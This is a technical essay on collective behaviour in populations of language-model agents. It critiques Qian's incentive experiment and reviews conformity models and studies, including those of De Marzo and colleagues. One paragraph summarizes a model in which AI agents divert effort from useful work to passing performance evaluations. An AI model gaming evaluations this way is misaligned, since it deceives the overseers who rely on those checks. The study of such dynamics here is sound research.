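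One population, with γ = 2 and g = 0.25, settled even further away, at an average position of 6.97, where the reward is about 1.75. The reward was 2 at the target and 3 at the peak, so every agent in that population would have received a higher reward if they had all moved to either.

The dividend also complicates the finding that V collapsed, because it pays agents to agree. The experiment shows that these agents didn't sustain diversity when it cost them money. Runs with J = 0, or with a small penalty for crowding, would show whether they also lose diversity when they aren't paid to agree.

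### The bonus creates two peaks

In Qian's theory, control pulls on an agent at any distance from the target, but in the experiment an agent receives the bonus only at position 0. With γ = 6 and g = 0.7, an agent that moves from position 12 towards the target one step at a time earns 0.7 less after each step, until its pay has fallen from 8.4 to 0.7 at position 1. The last step raises its pay to 6.

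The pay rule therefore has peaks at 0 and 12, with lower pay in between. As the levers change, the best choice jumps directly from one peak to the other. This jump does not involve any degree of goal dispersion.

A different form of control would give a smooth response from the same kind of agent. Suppose the principal replaced the bonus with a charge of ck²/2 for choosing position k, so that each further step from the target cost more than the one before. Up to position 12, an agent would earn

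gk − ck²/2

which is highest at k = g/c. With g = 0.7, the best position is 7 if c = 0.1, 5 if c = 0.14, and 2 if c = 0.35. Twenty identical agents that always chose the best-paid position would have V = 0 throughout, yet their average would move gradually as the charge rose.

The charge has to apply everywhere, but its shape matters too. A charge of ck, which is the same for each step, leaves an agent with (g − c)k. The best position is then 12 when g exceeds c and 0 when c exceeds g, so the response jumps again.

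This example weakens the link Qian draws between collapse and the step. The selection model responds smoothly only with dispersion, but agents with no dispersion can also respond smoothly if the best-paid position moves smoothly.

It also shows that the prediction about powers of g and γ was less distinctive than it seems. The residual g/c in the example doubles when g doubles and halves when c doubles. This is the pattern Qian was looking for, but here it arises without selection. If the test with graded control had succeeded, Qian would still have needed to check that the residual also changed with V.

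Qian acknowledges that the bonus stated in the prompt isn't the same quantity as the theory's γ, and he planned to fit a constant to convert one into the other. A constant can correct for a bonus that is too weak or too strong by a fixed factor, but it can't correct for the bonus being paid at only one position when the theory's pull acts at all of them.

### Agents moved, but resources did not

Selection in the theory works by shifting resources between agents, but in the experiment all agents kept equal weight however much they were paid. The average therefore moved only when agents chose new positions. Qian lists this equal weighting among the study's simplifications.

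In Price's equation, the covariance between resources and goals was zero throughout, so all the change came from the other term. Even if the agents had kept a wide spread of positions, the game would not have produced the drift Vg.

The replicator equation can also describe agents that keep equal resources but copy agents with higher payoffs. Variety matters there too, because agents can't copy a position that no one holds. Qian's agents didn't need to copy because they could read the payoff for each position. If they were all at position 0, they could move to 12 in one round even if no agent had tried it before.

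The companion experiment did let resources move. Agents bet against one another until the best-informed one held nearly all the money. The experiment's main predictions, about information and growth, held within the limits Qian had set.

A closer test of the residual formula would give agents persistent goals and let their earnings determine how much of the population's budget they control. It would also need a different pass criterion, because Qian's range of −1.4 to −0.6 for the power of γ excludes the −2 that constant noise would produce. Comparing the residual with Vg/γ, using the V measured in each condition, avoids this problem. Qian's plan included a loose version of this comparison, which required agreement within a factor of three, but it also used the fixed range of powers.

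### Where the step lies

The conditions leave a wide gap around the point where the peak reward equals the bonus. The grid had no conditions with 12g/γ between 0.5 and 1.33, and the additional runs included one at 1.29 but none between 0.5 and 1.29. Qian places the step at a ratio of 1, where it would be expected from the pay rule, but the data would fit a step at 0.7 or 1.2 equally well.

They would also look the same if there were no sharp step. Perhaps one population in ten leaves the target at a ratio of 0.7, half at 0.9 and most at 1.1. The average across runs would then rise gradually, even though each population held a single position. Individual populations might also keep a mixture of goals when the two payments are nearly equal. An agent that slightly misjudges pay would have the most reason to vary its choice there, and Qian collected no data in that range.

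Counting the additional runs, all 48 runs with a bonus larger than the peak reward ended exactly on the target. But in all of these runs the bonus was at least twice the peak reward. The split outcomes all came from conditions in which the peak reward was larger, so no population in the experiment stayed at the peak when the bonus was larger.

Testing five more ratios (0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.15) with the original eight seeds would add 40 runs. Based on the cost of the first 104 runs, these would cost well under $100.

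### The same starts lead to the same outcomes

Qian writes that near the boundary "the seed decides", and suggests that random sampling early in a run can determine where a population ends. Comparing the same seed across conditions points to a different cause. The table gives the average final position for six of the seven conditions in which the peak reward exceeded the bonus, including the additional condition, γ = 6.5.

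| Seed | γ = 6.5, g = 0.7 | γ = 18, g = 2 | γ = 6, g = 0.7 | γ = 2, g = 0.25 | γ = 6, g = 2 | γ = 2, g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 12.9 | 12.8 | 13.0 | 12.9 | 12.0 | 12.9 |
| 2 | 13.0 | 12.9 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| 3 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 14.9 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| 5 | 12.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
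| 6 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 7.0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 7 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

For five of the eight seeds, the runs in all six conditions ended within half a position of the same place. Seed 4 always led to a group near 15, and seed 0 to one near 10. The likely explanation is the starting set-up, because the seed fixes it, whereas the model's own random draws were new in each condition. If a run begins with several agents near 10, others may join them and the group may stay there.

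The runs that reached the target despite the larger reward elsewhere show the same pattern. Each of the three grid conditions near the boundary had one such run, and it was seed 5 every time. If each run's outcome were a separate random draw, the chance of getting the same seed in all three would be 1 in 64. Seed 5 ended at 12 in the conditions where the peak reward was at least four times the bonus, so a favourable start was enough only when the two were fairly close.

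New random draws in each run still had some effect. With g = 0.7, seed 5 ended near the target when γ was 6 but at position 12 when γ was 6.5. A larger bonus for choosing the target can't have driven the agents away from it. This population was probably about equally likely to reach either outcome, and the random draws decided which one it reached in each run.

Bistability is a reasonable name for this, since two populations under identical pay can end in different places. The difference could come from where the agents start or from later random draws. A principal could predict an outcome that depends on the start, and perhaps change it by choosing where the agents begin, but would have no such control over an outcome that depends on later draws. Repeating seed 5 twenty times with the same γ and g would show how much each source contributes.

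Reusing the seeds also reduces the amount of independent evidence. It helps in comparing conditions, because each starting set-up can be compared with itself, but it is a poor way to estimate how often populations split. The three unusual runs all come from seed 5, one of only eight set-ups. The 95% confidence interval for the share of set-ups that would behave like it is from below 1% to about 53%.

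### Comparing the two levers

Qian also tested whether lowering g works better than raising γ, as his advice to "spend first on g" implies. He started from γ = 6 and g = 0.7, where the average residual was 10.59, and changed one parameter at a time by 0.5. Raising γ to 6.5 increased the residual to 12.08. Lowering g to 0.2 brought it to zero in all eight runs. He repeated both changes from γ = 18 and g = 0.7, but those populations were already on the target and stayed there.

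Raising γ by 0.5 adds 0.5 to the payoff at the target, while cutting g by 0.5 takes 12 × 0.5 = 6 from the payoff at the peak. These changes raised γ by 8% and lowered g by 71%. At the start, the payoff was 2.4 higher at the peak than at the target. The increase in γ closed about a fifth of that gap, while the cut in g reversed it, leaving the payoff 3.6 higher at the target.

A principal could close the gap exactly by raising γ to 8.4 or by lowering g to 0.5. Either change shifts pay by 2.4, so the pay rule favors neither. In the comparison, a change large enough to reverse the order of the two payments had an effect, but a smaller change did not.

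The apparent harm from raising γ comes almost entirely from seed 5. Its increase from 0.25 to 12.00 accounts for 1.47 of the 1.49 increase in the average over eight runs.

Qian's pre-registered rule for comparing the levers measured noise using the conditions that had enough dispersion. No condition did, so the rule produced no result. He therefore calls the comparison inconclusive and labels his interpretation exploratory. In the theory paper, he describes the experiment's result as consistent with his advice on incentives but not a planned test of it.

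He nevertheless concludes more generally that intervening in such a population has no measurable effect unless it moves the agents from one attractor to another. But the experiment compared separate populations whose incentives differed from the start, whereas an intervention would change the incentives of a settled population. If agents stay together once they have agreed, a population settled at position 0 might remain there after the peak reward exceeds the bonus, and one settled at 12 might remain there after the bonus exceeds the peak reward. Testing this would require slowly raising γ within a run and then lowering it again, with enough rounds at each value for the agents to move.

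## How noise, conformity and pay combine into a gradual or sudden response

Qian varied what his agents could earn, but he didn't measure how reliably they picked the better-paid position or how strongly they followed one another. A model with only two options shows how these two influences combine with pay. Depending on how strong they are, the model's population doesn't respond to changes in pay, shifts gradually, or stays where it is and then shifts suddenly.

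### One agent's choice

Every agent chooses between options A and B. Let m be the share of agents on A minus the share on B, so m is −1 when everyone is on B, 0 when the population splits evenly and 1 when everyone is on A. Option A pays Δ more than B. An agent also gains J times the share of other agents that make the same choice. This gain is J(1 + m)/2 on A and J(1 − m)/2 on B, a difference of Jm, so in total A is worth Δ + Jm more than B.

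The equations are the same whether J represents a payment, like the coordination dividend in Qian's game, or the agent's trained tendency to agree.

An agent that never made mistakes would choose A whenever Δ + Jm was positive. To allow for mistakes, the model uses the logistic choice rule:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(Δ + Jm)))

Here λ is the choice precision. If A is worth 2 more than B, an agent with λ = 1 picks A 88% of the time, and one with λ = 3 picks it 99.8% of the time.

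Some choices by language models follow this curve. In *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026), a model guessed which of two boxes a coloured ball had come from. Its answers were almost deterministic at a sampling temperature of 0, and fitted the curve with λ = 13.25 at a temperature of 0.5 and 8.93 at 1. If sampling were the only source of error, doubling the temperature would have halved λ, but λ fell by only a third. De Marzo and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 barely changed how their agents responded to a majority. Raising the temperature may therefore add little noise.

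Logistic choice doesn't always describe behaviour well. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, had seven models play a bluffing game. Each model's average rate of bluffing predicted its other choices at least as well as any version of logistic choice they tried. They also warn that λ depends on the units of pay. Stating the same pay in cents instead of dollars multiplies every payment figure by 100 and divides the fitted λ by 100.

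A low estimate of λ may also come from wrong assumptions about what the agent values. An agent that often turns down the higher-paying option may be careless, or it may care about something else, such as the other player's earnings. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) therefore estimated preferences and precision together, from choices in three games that set private gain against the common good. The joint estimates predicted new choices better than assuming the models planned perfectly.

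### From one agent to a population

In a large population of identical agents, the share on A equals P(A), so m = 2P(A) − 1. Substituting the logistic rule gives

m = tanh[λ(Δ + Jm)/2]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and is steepest at zero. With β = λJ/2 and h = Δ/J, this becomes

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

The conformity strength β is the product of precision and the value of matching, so it is small if agents like to conform but choose carelessly, or if they choose precisely but don't care what others do. The bias h is the pay difference divided by the value of matching. At h = 0.5, the extra pay for choosing A is worth half as much to an agent as having everyone else make the same choice rather than no one.

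The average m appears on both sides of the equation because the agents respond to a majority made up of their own choices. A solution is a value of m that produces the same m when the agents respond to it.

Brock and Durlauf (2001) developed this model in economics in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions* and showed that several self-consistent averages can exist once social influence exceeds a threshold. Physicists know the equation from the Curie-Weiss model of a magnet, in which each atom points up or down and responds to the average direction of the others. In that model, β is the inverse of temperature and h is an outside magnetic field. De Marzo and colleagues fitted the same equation to the opinions of language model agents. According to *Integrating economic and psychological insights in binary choice models with social interactions*, distributions of random error other than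 the one behind the logistic rule can also produce several equilibria.

### Four kinds of response

When λ is close to zero, neither pay nor the majority has much effect. With λ = 0.01 and no conformity, an extra payment of 6 raises A's share from 50% to 51.5%.

With larger λ, the outcome depends on β. Suppose that both options pay the same, chance pushes A's share from 50% to 55%, and all the agents then choose again, round after round. If β = 0.5, the share falls to 52.5%, then to about 51%, and the population returns to an even split. If β = 2, the share grows to 60%, 69%, 82% and 93%, and settles at 98%.

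A small change in m changes the agents' next choices by β(1 − m²) times as much. Disturbances die out if this feedback slope is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. Since 1 − m² is never more than 1, every disturbance dies out when β < 1. The population then has a single resting state for each level of pay and responds smoothly to changes in pay.

With β > 1, there can be two attractors. For example, when β = 2 and h = 0.1, A pays slightly more. A population that starts with more than 40% of its agents on A ends with about 99% there. One that starts with fewer than 40% ends with about 3.5% on A, even though its agents would earn more if they all moved to A together.

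A population's behaviour can change suddenly even if its agents don't want to conform. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models a market in which AI agents can divert effort from useful work to a proxy such as passing performance evaluations. If many agents do so, common losses become more likely and useful work earns less, which makes diversion more attractive for the rest. The feedback slope is below 1 at the low-diversion and high-diversion equilibria and above 1 at the one between them. The agents put the same weight on passing evaluations at all three equilibria, so their behaviour could jump with no change in their goals.

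The remaining case is J = 0 with large λ. The equation is then m = tanh(λΔ/2), which gives only one value of m for each Δ, but m can rise very steeply with Δ. With λ = 20, A's share rises from 10% to 90% as Δ goes from −0.11 to 0.11. This would look like a jump in an experiment that changed pay in steps of 0.5, so isolated agents could produce the step in Qian's game.

### The edge of the two-state region

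If A's extra pay keeps growing, the attractor near B eventually disappears. Just before that, it meets the dividing point between the two basins, where the feedback slope is exactly 1. Setting β(1 − m²) = 1 gives m = −√(1 − 1/β) for a population on the B side. Rearranging the population equation as h = artanh(m)/β − m, where artanh is the inverse of tanh, then gives the bias at the edge:

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

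For β = 1.5, the square root is 0.577 and its artanh is 0.658, so h_c = 0.577 − 0.658/1.5 = 0.138. For β = 2, h_c = 0.707 − 0.881/2 = 0.266.

| β | Share on A at equal pay, for a population on the B side | Bias h_c at which the population leaves B | Share on A just before the jump | Share on A just after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 0.047 | 30% | 87% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 0.138 | 21% | 96% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.266 | 15% | 99% |
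| 3 | 0.3% | 0.434 | 9% | almost 100% |

With β = 2 and J = 1, the population switches from B to A only when A pays 0.27 more than B, and it switches back only when A pays 0.27 less. However large β becomes, the switching threshold stays below h = 1, because beyond that point A's extra pay is worth more to an agent than conforming, even if everyone else is on B.

According to *Discrete Choices under Social Influence* (2007), Gary Becker suggested that multiple equilibria might explain why some sellers don't raise their prices even though demand persistently exceeds supply. In the two-option model, a seller who raised the price past the threshold would lose most customers at once, and restoring the old price wouldn't bring them back.

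### Why a collapsed population ignores small changes

Differentiating the population equation with respect to h shows how far a small change in bias moves the average. The slope of tanh is 1 − m², so

dm/dh = β(1 − m²)(dm/dh + 1)

and solving for dm/dh gives

dm/dh = β(1 − m²) / [1 − β(1 − m²)]

If A counts as +1 and B as −1, the average squared position is 1, so the goal dispersion V equals 1 − m². The sensitivity is therefore βV/(1 − βV).

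The numerator, βV, is the direct effect of the change on the agents' choices. Dividing by 1 − βV adds the effect of the agents' responses to one another. In *Non-Market Interactions*, Glaeser and Scheinkman (2001) call the ratio of the population's response to the individual response the social multiplier. When the agents are evenly split, the multiplier is 2 for β = 0.5 and 10 for β = 0.9.

With β = 0.9, raising h from 0 to 0.05 increases A's share from 50% to 66%. With β = 2 and a population already settled on B, the same change increases A's share only from 2.1% to 2.7%, because nearly all of those agents have a clear reason to stay with B and a small payment sways very few of them.

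In the selection model, too, pay has less effect when dispersion is lower, since Qian's residual is Vg/γ. But selection can act only on differences that agents carry from one round to the next, whereas V in the two-option model can consist entirely of fresh random choices. In the two-option model, a population that ignores small changes in pay can also move all at once after a larger one. Dispersion grows as pay approaches the point where the population jumps. For β = 2, V rises from 0.08 at equal pay to 0.5 at that point, so a principal who watched individual choices might see more agents deviating before the jump.

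### Agents with different leanings

So far, agents have behaved differently only by chance. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) instead gave each person a fixed threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in. He imagined a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would stop at one person. The two crowds have almost identical preferences, so Granovetter warns against inferring what individuals want from what the group does.

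If F(r) is the share of people with a threshold of r or less, a share r of rioters in one round leads to a share F(r) in the next. This is the same kind of equation as before, with the spread of thresholds in place of random error. The population average alone therefore can't show whether agents are identical and error-prone or varied and precise. Individual choices can distinguish the two, because the same agents stay on B round after round in a varied population, while the dissenters keep changing in an error-prone one.

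A simple case shows how varied leanings smooth the response. Suppose that agents make no errors, but each has a personal bias b in addition to the shared h, and these biases are spread evenly from −w to w. An agent picks A if b + h + m is positive. While both options have supporters, the share on A is (w + h + m)/(2w), which gives m = (h + m)/w, or

m = h/(w − 1)

With w = 2, the average rises in proportion to h until everyone is on A at h = 1. Each agent switches abruptly, but at a different value of h, so the population responds smoothly to pay. At equal pay, half the agents stay on each side indefinitely, whereas identical agents with the same J and no errors would all end up on the same side.

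If w is less than 1, the split is unstable. A population on B stays there until its most A-leaning agent switches, at h = 1 − w, and then the rest follow. This jump happens at h = 0.5 if w = 0.5, and at h = 0.1 if w = 0.9. More variety makes the jump come earlier, and enough variety removes it.

Granovetter found a similar effect when he gave his crowd thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25. As he increased the standard deviation, the number of rioters rose slowly to about 6, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. Giving agents more varied personas could likewise cause a sudden shift in a population that would have stayed stable if its agents were more similar.

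Varied leanings and random errors can also occur together. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make threshold cascades less sensitive to small differences in group composition, and therefore more predictable. For example, in Granovetter's second crowd, someone with threshold 2 who joined by mistake would restart the riot. Physicists study the combination as the random-field Ising model. *Non-equilibrium time-dependent solution to discrete choice with social interactions* (2021) describes this model as likely to be more realistic, but recommends starting with Brock and Durlauf's simpler model when fitting data.

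### Small populations blur the jump

In a population of 20 or 50 agents, a few chance choices can tip the group into the other stable state before pay reaches the level at which the current state stops being stable. Different runs therefore tip at different levels of pay, so the average over runs changes more gradually than a single run does.

Larger populations change sides by chance far less often. If agents in the two-option model choose one at a time, with β = 1.5 and equal pay, every ten extra agents roughly triple the typical time before the group changes sides. A group of 100 would take about ten thousand times as long as a group of 20.

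Runs can also differ because chance determines who is in the group. Granovetter considered crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city in which thresholds were spread evenly from 0% to 99%. About half of these crowds would end with no rioters or just one, although everyone would riot in a crowd whose thresholds matched the city's distribution exactly. Random seeds that assign different personas to agents could make runs differ in the same way.

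Group size also affects whether V falls all the way to zero. When all agents are on A and pay is equal, each new choice is B with probability of about e^(−2β), so N agents produce about N·e^(−2β) dissenters. This is less than one if β exceeds (ln N)/2, which is 1.5 for 20 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2025) uses (ln N)/2 as the boundary between partial and full coordination. The time a group takes to agree grows logarithmically with N when β is above this boundary and exponentially when β is below it, so a large group with β below the boundary may have a clear majority and never become unanimous.

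### Telling a jump from a steep curve

Glaeser and Scheinkman warn that models with multiple equilibria are empirically indistinguishable from models with large social multipliers. Someone who can only observe a society can't do much about that, but a researcher can restart a population of language model agents from any state and hide the agents from one another. The table lists what the two-option model predicts for each test.

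| Test | Precise agents without influence (J = 0, large λ) | Strong influence, one attractor (β just below 1) | Two attractors (β above 1, pay nearly equal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start all agents on A, then all on B, at the same pay | same final state | same final state, reached slowly | different final states |
| Raise pay in fine steps, then lower it | same path both ways | same path, if each step lasts long enough | different paths |
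| Enlarge the population | same average, less scatter between runs | curve steepens, then stops changing | jump sharpens, chance switches become rare |
| Hide the other agents' choices | step remains | curve flattens | the two paths merge into one |

The steps in pay must be smaller than the range over which a steep curve rises, or the sweep will miss the rise. The researcher also has to look at the outcome of each run, not just the average. If the gap between the paths for rising and falling pay shrinks as each step lasts longer, slow adjustment or chance switching causes at least part of the gap.

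The isolated agents should go through the same two-way sweep of pay, because an agent that tends to repeat its earlier actions, as in the model by Abels and colleagues, could lag behind a change in pay even when alone. Without this control, that lag would look like group hysteresis.

Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, combined several of these tests in a study of beliefs. They told a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, how many of its ten peers accepted a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston. The model's probability of accepting the claim too followed an S-shaped curve as that number increased. They then let 30 agents influence one another, and found that the final share of believers fell sharply, from nearly everyone to a small minority, as they made the claim less plausible. Near the transition, runs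 under identical conditions ended at either extreme.

These split outcomes are weaker evidence of two attractors than they look, because agents in that test could adopt the belief but never drop it. In a further test where agents could also drop it, Banerjee and Moghaddas gradually added permanent believers until the whole population agreed, then removed them, and the agreement survived. However, agents that already believed the claim answered a different question, whether to maintain or abandon it, so part of the persistence may come from each agent's reluctance to change its mind. De Marzo and colleagues avoided this problem by not showing agents their own previous opinion.

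A more demanding test would first show individual agents made-up majorities at several levels of pay. The researcher could estimate λ and J from the agents' choices and then, before running the population, predict where it should jump.

### Weak and strong models on one scale

In Qian's earlier attempts, the small model's agents scattered their choices whatever the pay, while the frontier model's agents concentrated theirs. The two-option model can account for both results if λ is near zero for the small model and large for the frontier model. A language model with λ between those values should respond smoothly to pay as long as λ is below 2/J, which keeps β below 1. Its dispersion would come from unreliable choices, so it wouldn't mean that the agents had different lasting goals.

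Qian's results give a rough lower limit for λ if we treat his game as a choice between positions 0 and 12 and assume that matching the whole group added the stated dividend of 1. With γ = 6 and g = 0.25, position 0 paid 3 more than position 12 before the dividend, and all 1,920 measured choices in that condition were position 0. This suggests an error rate below about 0.16% and therefore a λ of at least 1.6. With J = 1, β is then at least 0.8, so even perfect agreement over that many choices doesn't establish that β was above 1.

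The run that stayed near the target with γ = 18 and g = 2 is stronger evidence of influence. Position 12 paid 6 more in that run, and in the two-option model a population can stay with the lower-paid option only if the pay difference is smaller than J. J would therefore have to exceed 6, so either the stated dividend of 1 added up over several neighbours or the agents conformed more than pay alone would explain. Alternatively, the population may still have been moving away from the target when the run ended after 18 rounds.

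This account is an interpretation, since no experiment has yet fitted λ and J to the same paid game across models of different ability. Placing the models on a single scale may also be wrong, because the small model may not have understood the payments at all. Multiplying every payment by ten would help distinguish low precision from a failure to understand. An agent with low precision should begin to respond, while one that doesn't understand the payments should keep scattering its choices.

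## Measured conformity: when a visible majority overrides an agent's own leaning

De Marzo and colleagues directly measured conformity strength β and bias h for opinions that earned the agents no reward. They tested nine language models on 100 pairs of opposing positions and found that a population can often stay with a position its agents lean against.

### One agent's response to the others

Most of the opinion pairs were political, such as mandatory or voluntary voting, and six were matters of taste, such as pizza or pasta. In a population of 50, the software picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of the other 49 with the opinion each supported, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The software shuffled the list and invented new names at every step, so no agent could gain a reputation.

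For each size of majority, the researchers estimated how often an agent chose the first position. For almost every model and pair, the answers followed the S-shaped curve of the two-option model. The steepness of the curve gives β, and its midpoint gives h, because an agent is equally likely to pick either position when m = −h. For example, an agent with β = 2 and h = 0.2 picks A 69% of the time when the others are evenly split. It still favors A until 60% of them support B, at which point it picks each position half the time. If they all support B, it picks A only 4% of the time.

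Because h comes from answers the model gave while shown a list, it may differ from the leaning the model shows when asked alone.

### How often a group can settle against its leaning

With β = 2, the two-state region ends at h = 0.27, so the agent above is inside it. If 36 or more of 50 such agents start on B, the group should settle with about 94% on B, even though each would usually choose A if the others were evenly split.

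When populations of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they always moved to self-identification. When 70% of the agents started on biological sex classification, some runs ended at each extreme, and when 90% did, nearly every run stayed with that majority. Gemma populations chose renewable energy over fossil fuels from every starting split. Llama 3.1 8B populations moved to self-identification from every starting split, so the outcome depends on both the model and the topic.

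More than 60% of the pairs fell inside the two-state region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini and about 30% for ChatGPT (GPT-5 mini). These shares were measured with one list of topics and one prompt. When the researchers tried four other introductions to the prompt, the curve kept its shape, but β and h shifted enough to move some pairs across the region's boundary.

To check the boundary, the researchers drew 20 pairs at random for each model and started ten populations per pair with 95% of the agents on the side opposite to the bias. Populations inside the predicted region tended to stay on that side, and those outside it returned to the side the bias favoured. This confirms that measurements of single agents can predict group behaviour, but the conditions were favourable because the populations used the same prompt as the measurements and the set-up suited a mean-field model.

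De Marzo and colleagues call the stuck populations "misaligned", meaning that the group holds the position opposite to its agents' own leaning, as a population stuck on pasta would.

### Tipping a group, and tipping it back

The researchers also added stubborn agents, which always supported the same position. When 35 of them backed biological sex classification, a Gemma population of 50 switched to that position and kept it after the stubborn agents left. On energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

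The hysteresis test started with 30 stubborn agents on one side, reduced them to zero, added up to 30 on the other side, and then reversed the sequence. On the gender pair, the population kept its position until it switched abruptly, and the switch happened at a different point in each direction.

Some of that gap may exist because the software started measuring only 50 updates after each change in the number of stubborn agents. If each update was one agent's choice, as in the rest of the experiment, about 36% of the agents had not yet had a chance to respond. The runs from opposite starts and the lasting effect of the 35 stubborn agents also support the case for two attractors, so it doesn't depend on the sweep.

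The measured β and h also predicted how many stubborn agents it takes to tip a group, and the observed numbers clustered around the predictions. By the same formula, tipping a group away from its leaning can take far more stubborn agents than bringing it back. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, a group of 50 takes about 20 stubborn agents to tip away from its leaning, but only three to bring back.

De Marzo and colleagues' formula suggests that a few stubborn agents can tip a group only near the edge of the two-state region, where conformity is just strong enough to hold the group together. With no bias, the stubborn agents must number about 10% of the ordinary ones at β = 1.5, 19% at β = 2 and 32% at β = 3. De Marzo and colleagues warn that fewer than 10% can sometimes be enough, but they associate this with pairs deep inside the region.

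### What the agents had to go on

These agents had no task, no evidence and nothing to gain or lose. They could rely only on their training and the list of other agents' opinions, so their answers are weak evidence about a goal that an agent is working towards. In the two-option model, a reward would add to h and could move a pair out of the two-state region. The experiment also doesn't cover choices among three or more positions, or agents who see only a few others.

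The researchers also switched reasoning off or set it to the minimum. Reasoning might make an agent notice that a list of names and opinions contains no arguments, but it might also make the agent count the majority more exactly and follow it more closely.

Within each of three model families, the larger model tended to have the higher β, but the difference was large only for Qwen2.5. By contrast, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment by Weng and colleagues in which all eleven models conformed but the larger ones were more independent. The other agents in that experiment gave right or wrong guidance, so a more capable model could rely on knowing the answer, which it cannot do when choosing between cats and dogs. The same review cites work by Zhu and colleagues in which a model's uncertainty predicted how far it conformed, which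 fits this explanation.

### Whether large groups conform less

In an earlier study, De Marzo and colleagues tried to remove bias altogether. Their agents chose between meaningless labels, such as "k" and "z", and the software randomly swapped them so that a preference for one letter would cancel out. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimity in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

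For most models, β fell as the group grew. The researchers defined a critical group size as the point where β drops to (ln N)/2, their boundary for full coordination. This size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still above the boundary at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried. In another simulation, a group of 150 Llama agents split in two when it failed to agree, and the resulting groups kept splitting until they were small enough to agree.

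Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, attributes the decline to a limit on perception. He repeated the measurement on six models with the same prompt. When 75% of the list supported one label, agents followed it at every group size, and only their response to narrow majorities weakened as the list grew. When he added the exact count for each label to GPT-4o's prompt, the decline disappeared. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 showed no decline even without the count.

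One of Itkin's controls fits this account less well than he suggests. When he asked GPT-4o only which label was more common, its answers did not get worse with longer lists. He takes this as evidence that prompt length is not the cause, but it also means that GPT-4o could find a narrow majority in a long list. De Marzo and colleagues had also found no major difference in simple counting tasks as lists grew. Perhaps the models can count when asked to, but don't count carefully when asked which opinion they support. Supplying the count would help whether or not this explanation is right.

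Itkin's critical sizes are much larger, about 900 for GPT-4o, partly because he defines critical size differently, as the group size at which β falls to 1 and the majority dissolves. DeepSeek's β stayed near 1.9 in his tests, so it has no critical size by his definition, though it has one of about 45 agents by the earlier definition. A larger DeepSeek group would fluctuate around 97% of agents on one side.

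In the newer experiment, De Marzo and colleagues measured Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini in groups of 20 to 500. As groups grew, β stayed level or rose slightly, while the bias tended to shrink. A higher β and a smaller bias both make it easier for a large group to get stuck. The difference from the earlier result could come from the newer models or from using positions that had meanings, and the study doesn't separate the two. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) also found no trend in GPT-4o-mini's conformity rate, which stayed at 55–65% in groups of 10 to 40 agents. However, its prompt told dissenting agents to share their thoughts "while fitting in".

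### Claims that need a certain number of believers

Banerjee and Moghaddas summarized their S-shaped curves by a threshold, the number of believing peers out of ten at which an agent is equally likely to accept or decline a claim. For a plausible forecast of tomorrow's temperature, the threshold was three if the believers were experts and 9.4 if they were unreliable. Telling the agent to expect a heat wave or a cold snap raised the threshold for a forecast of 22°C. Agents with a "hardened" persona accepted no claims, while "credulous" agents needed only one believer.

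The researchers measured thresholds for all 27 combinations of three claims, three kinds of source and three personas. Adding up separate effects for claim, source and persona explained 92% of the variation in Qwen2.5-3B and 80% in Mistral 7B, where an unreliable source almost entirely prevented conformity. They conclude that plausibility, source and persona all act through one quantity, how well the claim fits what the agent already believes.

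That quantity corresponds to h. If we count the peers who hadn't accepted the claim as opponents, a threshold of three believers in ten gives h = 0.4, and a threshold of 9.4 gives h = −0.88. On this reading, a description of the source can turn a leaning towards a claim into a strong leaning against it without changing the claim.

The conversion is rough because the prompt described the remaining peers as having "not weighed in", and silent peers probably put up less resistance than open opponents. The usual persona also described the agent as tending to accept a claim if enough trusted peers do, so some of the conformity came from following an instruction. De Marzo's prompts contained nothing similar.

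Thresholds also make the spread of a belief depend on the shape of the network. Banerjee and Moghaddas placed 30 agents either on a ring, where an agent's neighbours are often neighbours of each other, or on a random network with the same number of links. For a claim near the tipping point, belief reached 67% of the agents on the ring and 43% on the random network. An agent that needs several believing neighbours is more likely to have them when its neighbours are linked to each other.

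### Disagreement that fades gradually

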